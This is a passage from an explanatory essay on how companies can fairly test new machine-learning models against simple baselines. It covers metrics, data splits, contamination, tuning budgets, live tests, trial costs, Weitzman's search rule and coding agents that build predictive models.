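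The prior probability that a pretrained forecaster would noticeably improve the stock decision might therefore be 5%. Better information could help more than a better model. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) describes methods that add equipment data or expert judgement to the sales history, although the benefit of expert adjustments varies. If the manufacturer knows how many pumps are in use, how old they are and when customers service them, it could pool thousands of similar parts in one table. That would be a different problem to screen, with far more data, and either boosted trees or a tabular foundation model could be a reasonable choice.

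## Fixing the baseline and a fair test

Screening gives a company a rough idea of which model will perform better, but only a test on the company's own data can confirm it. The test requires an error measure, a set of test cases and a limit on tuning, and any of these choices can decide the result. It is safest to make them in a fixed order, and most of them before anyone sees the new model's results.

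### Six steps, in order

Suppose a phone company loses about 1,000 of its 50,000 customers each month, and its retention team has time to call 500 people. The company is considering using TabPFN to choose whom to call.

1. Write down the decision. The company picks 500 names on the first of each month, so the model may use only what the company knows on that day.
2. Choose the metric. Since the team calls 500 people, the natural measure is how many of the 500 customers with the highest scores go on to leave. AUC depends on the order of all 50,000 customers and can improve without any change to the call list. The company should also write down the smallest gain that would justify a switch, say 15 more leavers a month.
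3. Set aside test data that resemble deployment. Here that means the latest three months, which nobody touches during training or tuning.
4. Score a trivial predictor. A random list would contain about 10 leavers. A fixed rule, such as calling customers whose contracts are about to end, might find 60.
5. Tune a simple model. With a budget of 100 settings and two days' work, boosted trees might find 150.
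6. Admit the candidate, with the same data and the same tuning budget. TabPFN might find 160.

On these figures the company keeps its boosted trees, because the candidate finds only 10 more leavers a month and it needed to find at least 15 more to justify switching. If the company had skipped the fifth step, it would have compared 160 with 60 and switched. The order of the steps matters because an analyst who already knows that the candidate finds 160 leavers may stop improving the trees when they find 140, or keep improving them until they find 161.

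The threshold in the second step is easy to forget. Ebrahim and colleagues fixed their hypotheses before they ran any forecast, but they didn't say what result would count as confirming one, so they had to judge that afterwards from the overall pattern of the tests.

### Baselines built by a language model

A good simple model takes time to build, and people who have just developed a complicated one have little reason to spend that time. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could build the simple model instead. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in eight scientific fields, each of which had presented a new deep learning method in Nature, Science, Cell or a related journal since January 2024.

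For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and the test inputs without the answers. It had to write one script that ran for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors, with no pretrained weights. The researchers made five independent attempts per task and measured how much of the published model's gain over a trivial predictor each attempt recovered:

baseline strength = (baseline − trivial) / (published − trivial)

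If the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the published model 0.90 and the new baseline 0.88, the baseline strength is 0.38 / 0.40, or 95%. A value of 100% means the baseline matches the published model, and 0% means it is no better than the trivial predictor.

Over the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the typical attempt matched or beat the published model. The mean is lower than the median because six tasks had a strength below 50%. The inputs for all six were raw sequences, text codes for structures, or atomic coordinates instead of ready-made columns. But on several other tasks with similar inputs, the baselines nearly matched the published models. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

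These baselines were simple mainly in that they needed little computing. Half an hour on ordinary processors was often enough to come close to a score that a leading journal had published as an advance. The results don't show that neural networks are unnecessary, because while boosted trees appeared in 85 of the 157 successful scripts, PyTorch, a library for neural networks, appeared in 47.

The agent could often see the published score, because the task documentation stated it. In two longer runs, it used published scores to estimate its own test performance. Seeing the scores probably didn't inflate the results much. On nine tasks, the researchers removed the documentation and supplied the data with or without the text of the paper. The median strength was 88% with the text and 82 to 83% without it. Cutting the training data to a tenth lowered the median to 62%, and removing it altogether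 lowered the median to 17%, so the agent depended mostly on the data.

Ellington and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Claude may have been trained on some of the papers or datasets. The researchers compared Claude's baselines with published scores instead of rerunning the original models, and they couldn't always reconstruct a paper's test exactly. They also had to leave out studies with private data.

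The percentage can mislead. If the trivial predictor in the example scored 0.80 instead of 0.50, the same baseline would have a strength of only 80%. And if the scores are accuracies, a strength of 95% means 12 errors per hundred cases instead of 10, a difference that may matter a great deal in a hospital.

A company can use the same method as an inexpensive check on its own analysts. The company gives an agent the training data and the metric, hides the test answers and the candidate's score, and lets the agent work for an afternoon. If the agent's model beats the official baseline, that baseline was too weak. More time may help. On nine tasks, mean strength rose from 88% for a single attempt to 96% for five hours of repeated attempts, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

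### Predicting what a gene does

Researchers who study single cells have long disagreed about baselines. Biologists can switch a gene off or turn it up with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and then measure how active thousands of other genes become. They can't test every gene, let alone every pair of genes, so a model that predicted the results would save a lot of laboratory work. The candidates include scGPT and scFoundation, transformers pretrained on the gene activity of millions of cells.

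*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple baselines. The first test used data from an experiment that had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

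One of the baselines adds the effects of changing each gene alone. If turning up gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale, and turning up gene B raises it by 1, the baseline predicts that turning up both will raise it by 3. It uses no data on pairs, yet all seven deep models had substantially larger errors. The additive baseline can't predict cases in which the combined effect differs from this sum, so the deep models could have been useful there. But none of them found such cases better than a baseline that predicts no change.

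The second test was to predict the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in the training data. None of the deep models consistently beat a small linear model, or even the average of all the effects in the training data. The best method was a linear model pretrained on perturbation data from a different cell line, whereas pretraining on unperturbed cells helped little.

The papers that introduced these models compared them with other methods, but some of the comparisons were too easy. One rival, CPA, wasn't designed to predict the effects of unseen genes. The linear model in scGPT's own benchmark seems to have been set up so that it predicted no change for any unseen gene. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried to avoid being unfair to the deep models by asking the developers of each one to check their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the model's results worse,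 so the researchers kept the original version. Their study is also limited, because it covers only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and three of the foundation models weren't designed for this task.

*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) offers an explanation for the baselines' success. The foundation models it examines predict an effect well only when it resembles effects in the training data, and a simple model can reproduce such effects too. The paper also proposes using the distance between a prediction and the nearest training example as a warning sign. A laboratory could measure this distance for any model.

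Most re-evaluations from 2026 also favour simple models, though not always linear ones:

- Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, compared eight methods on six datasets. The best overall was a random forest that used a public catalogue of what each gene does. The same forest with scFoundation's numerical descriptions of genes came second, so a pretrained model can be a good source of inputs for a simple one, as Nubank found with LightGBM. The researchers ran every method with default settings, and tuning might change the order.
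- Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, predicted effects in kinds of cells that were absent from training. Their linear model beat the existing methods that, like it, use no outside biological knowledge.
- Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, studied other tasks, such as recognising cell types and infected cells. Simple linear methods matched or beat foundation models on the same splits, but the researchers used the foundation models as released, without fine-tuning them.

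Some results favour neural networks. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) describes one that beat a random forest, a linear model and a nearest-neighbour method, although its success comes from a design specific to perturbations. The most direct challenge concerns how models are usually evaluated.

### How the metric can decide the winner

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, argue that the usual metrics fail to separate good predictions from bad ones. A useful metric should score a near-copy of the true result much better than an uninformative guess. They tested 13 metrics against this standard on 14 datasets, and common ones such as mean squared error often failed. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the average, the no-change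 prediction, the linear model and, in some cases, even the additive baseline.

Other researchers had already found a fault in one popular measure, the correlation between predicted and actual changes relative to unperturbed cells. Perturbed cells tend to differ from unperturbed ones in similar ways, whichever gene the experimenter changed. A prediction of the average change therefore scores well even though it contains no information about the particular gene. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as established models, including scGPT, on ten datasets.

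In a November 2025 talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, who co-wrote the original comparison, responded that every alternative has drawbacks too. The table gives some of the drawbacks they listed.

| Measure | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Sensitive to outliers |
| Correlation of activity levels | Nearly always close to 1 |
| Correlation of changes from unperturbed cells | Shared changes make the average look good |
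| Correlation of changes from the average perturbed cell | Harder to interpret, and the right baseline is unclear |
| Share of truly surprising gene pairs found | Applies only to pairs |

The result also depends on which genes are scored. Scoring all genes can let noise hide the effect, but scoring only the most affected genes doesn't penalize a model for predicting changes in genes that didn't change.

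The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that the question is still open and that researchers should choose metrics to suit the intended application. For example, a laboratory that can run only 20 experiments could take the top 20 genes from each model and count how many have the effect it wants. This is the same kind of test as the phone company's list of 500 customers. A general metric can't replace it, because a model that is good at finding the strongest effects may be poor at predicting the average gene.

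Panagopoulos and colleagues reported a more mechanical fault in October 2026. Many models predict a single set of gene activities for each perturbation, but the scoring software requires one row per cell. Researchers therefore copy the prediction, perhaps 100 times, and the software treats the copies as independent cells when it tests for significant changes. When 100 copies are tested against 100 control cells, the copying multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6 without adding any information. A statistic of 0.5, which is ordinary noise, becomes 3.8, which would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tests. In the study, 67% of all tested combinations of perturbation and gene were scored as significant, including some with tiny predicted effects.

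This especially distorted precision, the share of genes on a model's list that are also on the true list. When the researchers lengthened the lists from 50 genes to the maximum, the winner by precision changed in 86.7% of comparisons. For each of the other three measures, the winner changed in at most a third. A company makes a similar mistake if it treats 10,000 payments by 50 customers as 10,000 independent test cases.

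Two quick checks would catch many bad metrics. One is to score both the trivial predictor and a nearly perfect prediction, and to reject the metric if the scores are close. The other is to confirm that the score changes when the model does. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) forecast daily rainfall at American weather stations, where about 73% of days are dry. The median forecast was zero on most days for every model, and the smallest version of Chronos had the same scaled error (MASE) as larger versions on more than 97% of the test periods. A buyer who relied on MASE would have concluded that model size makes no difference.

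### Test cases that don't match the job

*Beyond IID* illustrates the choice of split with two fraud analysts who have the same records. Alice investigates past transactions from the same period as her labelled ones, so a random split matches her task. Bob wants to stop new fraud, so he has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones.

If Bob used a random split, he would overestimate any model that exploits information from the test period. For example, the same stolen card might appear in both his training and test data, and the model would only have to recognise it. Alice would underestimate her model if she used a temporal split, because its training data would lack examples from the months she is investigating.

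The wrong split can also change which model wins. On two datasets with groups, the researchers compared the model rankings from a random split with those from a split that kept groups together. The rank correlations were 0.49 and 0.60, so about a quarter of the model pairs switched order on the first dataset and a fifth on the second.

Analysts can check this by scoring the baseline under both splits. If it does much better on the random one, it is probably using information that won't be available in deployment. In that case, the random split is safe only for someone in Alice's position. Analysts should also tune on the same kind of split as they test on. For a temporal split, they can move the cut-off date back several times, training on everything before each date and testing on the period after it. This shows whether a model's lead persists across periods.

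### Contamination

A pretrained model may have been trained on the data used to test it. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through the training and testing of 22 forecasting models. Only 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data. Some developers used a collection of Australian electricity data for pretraining, while others used it to test how well their models handle unfamiliar series. Overlaps are also hard to spot because the same data circulate under different names, with at least three for one set of electricity records.

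A company's private records are unlikely to be in a public model's training data, but related series can leak information about the same period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment with passenger numbers in Madrid. The researchers trained two models on data from buses, roads and trains, but none from the metro. One model's training data stopped before the test period, while the other's continued through it. The second model's error on the metro was 43% lower. A retailer that tests a model on its 2020 sales could be misled in the same way, since the model may have learned from other companies' figures how the pandemic unfolded.

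The effect may be much smaller in a model with a large and varied training set. Yang and colleagues tested Chronos on rain gauges whose records were in its training data and on nearby gauges whose records weren't, over the same years. Chronos was no more accurate on the gauges in its training data. After allowing for differences in difficulty, they put the possible advantage at less than about 5 to 6% of Chronos's prediction error. One reason is that Chronos was probably trained on each day's rainfall only about once. When they added copies of test series to the training data of several models, most needed 8 to 80 exposures before the advantage became measurable. Leakage may therefore matter more for popular datasets that appear in a training collection many times.

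The usual check for contamination is to test the model on data from after its training cut-off. The baseline should be tested on the same period, because newer data may be easier or harder to predict. In the rainfall study, the recent periods were easier to forecast for reasons unrelated to training. A company should therefore compare the candidate's lead over the baseline before and after the cut-off. If the lead disappears after the cut-off, that is a reason to suspect contamination.

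*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) points out that testing a model on later data doesn't make the subject new to it. A model trained on thousands of electricity series has a real advantage in forecasting next month's electricity demand, and an electricity company can count on it. But the company shouldn't expect the same accuracy on an unrelated series.

Contamination can more easily explain why a pretrained model wins a comparison than why it loses one. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applies this argument to a test of forecasting swings in financial prices. The paper could not rule out overlap with the training data, but widespread overlap would have made the pretrained models look better, and most of them still failed to beat the standard econometric method.

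### Unequal tuning and too few repeats

Comparing every model at its default settings favours pretrained models for tables, which are designed to work without tuning. In *Beyond IID*, these models ranked highest at default settings, while conventional ones, especially the neural network RealMLP, improved a lot with tuning. A company that would tune its boosted trees in practice should also tune them in the test.

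The company can check that each model got similar effort by logging the settings tried, the computing time, the staff hours and the columns supplied for each one. If the candidate got 200 hours and the baseline got two, the test has measured effort as much as architecture. Choosing the best of ten foundation models is also tuning, so it has to be done on validation data, with the final test data reserved for the winner. If a foundation model needs less work, the company can record that as a separate benefit.

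A test can also be unfair if it leaves out a strong competitor. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four foundation models for brain scans, including its own, with one another and with a convolutional network trained from scratch for each task. On public datasets, only the paper's own model beat the convolutional network on average. A hospital that had compared foundation models only with one another might have bought one that was no better than a network it could train itself.

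The remaining problem is that a model can look best by chance. Meyer and colleagues cite an analysis in which carefully picking four test datasets could make 46% of the models look like the best. Repeating the test on different cases reduces this risk, and small datasets need the most repeats. *Beyond IID* uses up to 60 splits for tables with fewer than 500 rows.

The phone company can estimate the role of chance from the customers on whom the two models disagree. Over three test months, TabPFN's lists contain 480 leavers and the boosted trees' lists 450. Most are the same people. Suppose 100 leavers appear only on TabPFN's lists and 70 only on the trees' lists. The standard error of the difference is then roughly the square root of their sum:

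30 ± 2 × √(100 + 70) ≈ 30 ± 26

TabPFN is probably better, but its true advantage could be from about 1 to 19 leavers a month. With a single test month, the range would have been about −5 to 25, and the company couldn't have told which model was better.

### Rules for a live test

A test on past data measures how well a model predicts which customers will leave, but the company wants to know which customers will stay because somebody called them. The customers most likely to leave may be the hardest to persuade. Only a live test that randomly assigns cases to the two models can measure each model's effect on how many customers stay.

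Such a test needs enough cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d in a rate p, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

A payment company that hopes to cut the share of disputed payments from 0.20% to 0.15% needs about 130,000 payments per group in a live test, which might take a day. If the phone company divides its customers and calls equally between the two models, TabPFN's half of the calls will reach about 5 more leavers a month. If one in five changes their mind, that saves one extra customer out of 25,000. Detecting that difference would take about 200 million customers per group, or more than 600 years at 25,000 a month. The phone company therefore has to rely on its test with past data, but it could use a live test for a larger question, such as whether the calls work at all.

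For companies with enough traffic, the live tests at Ant, LinkedIn and Tencent suggest some practical rules:

- Run the new model silently first, as Ant did with card payments. This can reveal slow responses and missing inputs before they affect customers.
- Assign people at random, not single events, if one event can influence the next. A customer who sees recommendations from both models can't show which one kept them interested.
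- Give both models the same limits, such as the share of payments they may block. Otherwise a model can catch more fraud simply by refusing more payments.
- Fix the main outcome, the number of cases and the end date in advance. A team that checks the results every day and stops as soon as the new model is ahead will often pick a winner by luck.
- Wait for slow outcomes, such as disputed payments and loan defaults.
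- Keep a small share of cases on the old model after the switch. Tencent's measured gain shrank as the new model took over more traffic, so the first estimate may not last.

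## What a trial costs and when it is worth running

The phone company's test of TabPFN would need little computing because the model is already trained. Most of the cost would be wages. An analyst would have to reconstruct what the company knew about each customer on the first of every month, tune the boosted trees and compare the call lists. If that takes three weeks at $800 a day, the company spends $12,000, and the analyst's other projects finish three weeks late. A trial that involves pretraining a large model can cost hundreds of times as much.

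### Zero-shot tests and training runs

A zero-shot test on data a company already keeps in good order may take an afternoon. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), Chronos-2 took 8.5 seconds on one graphics chip to forecast from 48 starting dates and had the best score at the seven-day horizon. Automatic ARIMA took 17 minutes. Tree ensembles took less than two minutes each, plus two or three minutes of tuning. A transformer trained from scratch with outside variables took 55 minutes and was the least accurate of the trained models.

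All of these are small amounts of computing, so a zero-shot test mainly saves staff time. In their energy benchmark, Obermeier and colleagues had to build a pipeline for XGBoost that generated candidate features from past values, kept the 50 most useful, tried 250 settings for every predicted quantile and then retrained the model. Chronos-2 needed none of these steps.

Licences can restrict even a free test. According to *TabPFN-3.5*, the licence lets companies test the released weights but rules out "competitive benchmarking for procurement decisions". It isn't obvious when an internal evaluation becomes part of a procurement decision, so a company testing TabPFN to choose a supplier should ask Prior Labs first.

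Pretraining a forecasting model can be cheap. Ansari and colleagues put the cost of training the original Chronos models at $252 for the smallest and $2,066 for the largest, which took 63 hours to train on one rented cloud machine. These sums cover a single training run for each model and leave out salaries, data collection and any experiments before the final design. For most companies, those would cost far more than the computing.

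### BloombergGPT

Large language models are much more expensive to train. Bloomberg, a financial data company, trained one with 50.6 billion parameters on both financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the final run used 512 graphics chips for about 53 days, or roughly 650,000 chip-hours. The researchers had a budget of 1.3 million chip-hours and planned to reserve about 30% of it for failures and restarts.

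Outside estimates of the cost differ because they count different hours. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper about financial training data, estimates the final run at $2.67 million, or about $4.10 per chip-hour. Another paper titled *FinGPT* (2023) estimates around $3 million for the whole chip-hour budget, at $2.30 per chip-hour. The whole budget would cost $5.3 million at the higher price. None of these figures includes salaries.

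Bloomberg's chief technology officer, Shawn Edwards, told the trade publication A-Team Insight that BloombergGPT performed much better "out-of-the-box" than custom models for each application, and reached the market faster. This was the usual argument for replacing many models with one. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested it on public data by comparing BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4, OpenAI's general model, and of smaller models trained for each task.

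| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular subject in news and social media | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering questions about earnings reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, although Bloomberg had designed its model for finance. The models trained for single tasks beat BloombergGPT on all five. Bloomberg's paper left such models out of its comparison because they had been tested under different conditions, so the paper doesn't show that they did better.

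The comparison has some weaknesses. Bloomberg made its own test splits for the two sentiment tasks, so small differences there mean little, and GPT-4 may have seen some of the public test data in training. Nobody outside Bloomberg could test GPT-4 on its twelve internal tasks. Still, these problems probably can't explain gaps of more than 30 points on two tasks.

The task-specific models had the advantage of plenty of suitable labelled examples, which a company may not have. The program that found names in financial agreements scored 83 after training on similar agreements, but only 17 after training on general text. BloombergGPT scored 61 after seeing 20 examples. Edwards's point about speed was therefore reasonable for new tasks with few labels, but GPT-4 was nearly as convenient, and Bloomberg didn't have to train it.

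A company estimating the gain from its own pretrained model should allow for how soon a general one may catch up. A model that would save $1 million a year is worth $5 million if it stays ahead for five years, but only $500,000 if it stays ahead for six months. OpenAI can spread the cost of a general model over all its customers, while Bloomberg had to recover its whole investment from its own products. Adapting an existing open model costs much less. The FinGPT project estimated less than $300 per training run, so a company could afford to repeat the training when markets change or a better open model appears.

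### Keeping one model or many

A company that adopts a model has to run it, watch for errors, retrain it and pay for licences. These costs are small for a monthly sales forecast but can be large for a model that serves customers in real time. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, recommends items with a transformer that generates a short identifier for each item, one token at a time. *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company couldn't reuse chatbot software unchanged. Kuaishou's model uses a different vocabulary at each step and has to track many candidate items at once, whereas a chatbot draws every token from the same vocabulary and usually continues a single text.

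The model's weights also change while it is in use, and at the busiest time of day Kuaishou's servers updated them 107 times a minute. The engineers therefore built their own serving system, which has run for more than nine months and answers nearly all requests to its main model within 35 milliseconds. The same system supports more than ten families of models, so Kuaishou's next sequence model should be cheaper to introduce than its first. A company with only one such model would have to recover the whole cost of its serving system from that model.

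Replacing many models with one reduces upkeep the most. Obermeier and colleagues argue that small or unusual energy forecasts, such as those for a single new solar plant, often don't justify the work of building a specialised model. New plants also lack the years of records that such a model needs. A pretrained forecaster could give an energy company usable forecasts where it previously had none. For tables, TabPFN-3.5 offers a smaller reduction of the same kind, because one set of weights now handles both classification and regression.

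Suppose a utility maintains 40 XGBoost forecasting models, and each takes three working days a year. At $800 a day, that comes to $96,000 a year. A shared pretrained model might take 30 days a year, plus half a day to check each series, for a total of $40,000. The utility would save $56,000 a year, or $1,400 per series. Switching is worthwhile even if the new forecasts are slightly worse, as long as the extra errors cost less than $1,400 a year for the average series.

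Much of this saving disappears if the utility keeps some of the old models. If it keeps XGBoost for half of the series, upkeep costs $80,000 and the saving falls to $16,000. Combinations of old and new models gave the best results in several comparisons, including Nubank's credit model and the electricity price forecasts, so a company that wants the most accurate forecasts may have to pay more for upkeep than it does now. One bad update to a shared model can also spoil all 40 forecasts on the same day, so the utility should rerun its tests before it accepts a new version.

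### Comparing the cost with the expected gain

A trial is worth running if its expected gain exceeds its cost. The gain should be what the company would save or earn over the model's useful life, minus the cost of keeping the model. Suppose a full trial costs $60,000, and there is a 20% chance that the new model is good, in which case it would bring in $500,000. If it isn't good, the company keeps its old model and gains nothing. The trial is then worth

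0.20 × $500,000 − $60,000 = $40,000

Now suppose the company can first run a $5,000 pilot, a small and quick version of the trial. The pilot passes 80% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, and the company runs the full trial only if the candidate passes.

If the company ran 100 projects of this kind, 20 would involve a good model. The pilots would cost $500,000 in total. They would pass 16 of the 20 good models and 8 of the 80 bad ones, so the company would run 24 full trials for $1.44 million. The 16 good models would bring in $8 million, leaving $6.06 million after the cost of the pilots and trials, or $60,600 per project. The pilots would reject four good models but save the cost of 76 full trials.

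The value of a pilot depends heavily on how promising the model looked beforehand:

| Chance that the model is good | Full trial at once | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$45,000 | −$260 |
| 5% | −$35,000 | $6,900 |
| 20% | $40,000 | $60,600 |
| 35% | $115,000 | $114,300 |
| 75% | $315,000 | $257,500 |

At a 5% chance, a full trial loses money on average, but a pilot makes the project worth pursuing. Above about 35%, the company does better without a pilot, because the good models a pilot would wrongly reject are worth more than the trials it would save. The payment company with a 75% chance of catching more fraud should therefore go straight to a full trial, if these costs and gains apply to it. The manufacturer of the pump seal also had a 5% chance, but the part sells only three times a year, so a better forecast can't be worth close to $500,000, and even a $5,000 pilot would waste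 money.

These results also depend on how accurate the pilot is. If it passed 40% of bad models instead of 10%, the project with a 5% chance would lose $10,200 on average instead of gaining $6,900. A company rarely knows such error rates exactly, so it should try a range of plausible values. If the decision is the same for all of them, the uncertainty doesn't matter.

### Ranking rival trials

A company often has several ideas for replacing the same model but can use only one in the end. Suppose that, besides the transformer above, it could spend $20,000 on better input columns for its boosted trees, with an 80% chance of a $150,000 gain. It is better to try the transformer first, even though a full trial of it has an expected net value of $40,000, against $100,000 for the work on the trees.

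Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem by giving each option a reservation value z, defined by

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

Here c is the cost of the trial, X is the uncertain gain and E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. If the company already had a gain of z in hand, it would be indifferent between running the trial and stopping. For a trial that brings in either R with probability p or nothing, the equation simplifies to

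z = R − c / p

For the transformer, z is $500,000 − $60,000 / 0.20 = $200,000. For the trees, it is $150,000 − $20,000 / 0.80 = $125,000. Weitzman's rule is to run the trial with the highest z first and stop once the best gain so far exceeds the z of every remaining trial.

The company should therefore start with the transformer. If that succeeds, the company has $500,000 and doesn't need to work on the trees. If it starts with the trees and gains $150,000, it should still try the transformer, because $150,000 is less than $200,000. The company tries the transformer in either order, but trying it first gives a 20% chance of saving the $20,000 cost of the trees. Starting with the transformer is therefore worth $120,000, compared with $116,000 for starting with the trees.

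More generally, the rule ranks ideas higher when they have a small chance of a very large gain, because a big success ends the search early. Outcomes below z don't affect the ranking, since the company can always fall back on something else. In Weitzman's example, one of two technologies is cheaper, quicker, less risky and better on average, yet the company should develop the other first.

A pilot lets a company abandon a project halfway, which the basic rule doesn't allow. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes an extension to projects with several stages, each with its own reservation value. With the $5,000 pilot, the transformer's starting value rises from $200,000 to about $379,000, because the company can back out cheaply. If the pilot succeeds, the value rises to $410,000, and if it fails, the value becomes negative and the company moves on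 to the next idea.

Weitzman's rule also assumes that the result of one trial gives no information about the others, which is often false for similar models. If a transformer fails to detect fraud because the order of events contains little information, another transformer will probably fail for the same reason. After each failure, the company should lower its estimate of similar candidates' chances of success and recalculate the values. When many options are related, even a nearly optimal order can be computationally hard to find, as Beyhaghi and Cai explain, but a spreadsheet is enough for three or four candidates.

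### What small runs can predict

A pilot usually uses less data, a smaller model or a shorter training run. Researchers predict the result of a full run by measuring how the error falls over several small runs and extending the curve. This can work well. For example, the molecular transformer's error at 306 million parameters matched a forecast from three smaller versions. But small measurement errors grow as the curve is extended further, and the curve may have the wrong shape.

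Suppose a model's error is 20% after training on 10,000 rows and 16% on 100,000. If every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by a fifth, the error on 10 million rows will be 10.2%. If the second measurement should have been 16.5%, the forecast becomes 11.2%. Or suppose that 8 points of the error are due to chance, which no amount of data can remove. Then the rest of the error fell from 12 points to 8 between the two runs, and the forecast is 11.6%. If the current model has an error of 11%, the company can't tell from these two runs whether the new one would beat it. A third run on more data would help, and so would an estimate of how much of the outcome is predictable at all.

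Small runs can also favour one kind of model. Tabular foundation models tend to lose their lead on very large tables, so a lender that tests TabPFN on a sample of 5,000 loans could approve it even if a task-specific model would do better on the full million. With a transformer that learns from scratch, the more likely error is to reject a good model after a short trial. In short training runs, larger versions of the molecular transformer that relied on rotated copies were less accurate, but a similar model did well after much longer training.

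Bloomberg's researchers chose the size of their model using the Chinchilla scaling laws, formulas that relate a training budget to the best model size and amount of text. The formulas came from other people's experiments with models that split text into tokens differently, and the researchers said it was an open question how well the formulas would transfer. For Bloomberg's budget, the formulas gave an optimum of about 1.1 trillion tokens, but the company had about 700 billion. After roughly 80% of one pass through that text, the error on held-out documents stopped falling, despite three reductions in the learning rate, and the researchers ended the run. This shows why a reserve in the budget is sensible, though it doesn't show that they chose the wrong size.

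### Coding agents and cheap specialised models

The calculations so far treat the old model as fixed. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, make it much cheaper to improve that model or build a new specialised one. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) presents ERA, a system developed by Google researchers. The user supplies a task and a score that measures success. A language model writes a program for the task, and a search method looks for variations that score higher. The system also draws on research ideas from outside sources. It reached expert level in fields such as analysing geographical data and predicting brain activity in zebrafish. For forecasting, it produced a new rule-based method that is very different from a large transformer.

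Agents have since improved quickly at building predictive models. The usual test is MLE-bench, which *Praxist* (2026) describes as 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for prediction contests. The competitions cover tables, images, text, time series and signals. An agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one against the human competitors. A 2025 system that used GPT-5 won medals in 35.1% of the competitions, with 12 hours for each. *Pro² Agent* (November 2026) reported medals in 76.0%, with 48 hours for each, and scores above the human median in 84.0%.

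Many medals come much sooner than that. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) won a medal on 54 of the 75 tasks in at least one of three runs, and had won 35 of them within four hours. Companies that can't send their data to an outside provider have weaker options. In *MLExpert* (2026), an open model with about 35 billion parameters won medals on 47% of the 22 easier tasks, and on 36% when a general-purpose coding tool replaced the paper's own software.

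Medal rates are only a rough guide. In one competition described in *MLE-World* (2026), an agent scored 0.99996 out of 1 but won no medal because 150 human teams had perfect scores. The same paper compares two agents, and the one that won twice as many gold medals produced a valid solution only 78% of the time, compared with 96% for the other. Most companies would prefer the more reliable agent. Medal rates can also depend heavily on an agent's experience with similar work. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) won medals on 77.3% of the easier tasks after building up a store of reusable skills, but on only 40.9% without it. The language models may also have learned from the public solutions to many old Kaggle competitions.

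Even so, cheap specialised models weaken the case for a transformer trial. Suppose an agent improves the company's boosted trees in a few days and brings in $300,000 of the possible $500,000. The transformer can now add only $200,000, so a full trial with a 20% chance of success loses $20,000 on average. With the pilot, the project is still worth $12,600. Weitzman's rule gives the same answers, because $300,000 is above the full trial's reservation value ($200,000) and below the pilot's ($379,000). The simple baselines that Claude built in half an hour suggest that such improvements are often possible.

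Agents can also reduce the cost of the trial. If an agent prepares the data and writes the code for the transformer, and the full trial costs $20,000 instead of $60,000, it is still worth $20,000 after the improvement to the trees. The company should therefore use the agent on the old model first, then recalculate the trial's value using its new cost and smaller gain.

All this assumes that the agent's work is at least harmless. Kaggle tasks come with clean data and a fixed measure of success, while a real project often starts with a vague or mistaken request. In *FDE-Gym*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 95 such projects, which experts had adapted from real work for companies. In one, a vice president at a drilling company asks for a daily summary email and a chat box. The real problem is an old program that wrongly attributes some downtime to the contractor, causing disputes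 that delay the company's compensation claims every month. The agent has to discover this from documents and simulated employees, then change the system.

A score of 0 means the customer is no better off than if the agent had done nothing, and 1 means the agent matched an expert's solution. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 0.56 and fully solved 14 of the 95 projects. The weakest models scored below zero on 60 to 83% of the projects. A deduction for taking up employees' time partly explains this, but the systems themselves were often harmful. Before the deduction, Mistral Small 4's system was worse than the old one in 51 projects, compared with one to four for the three leading models.

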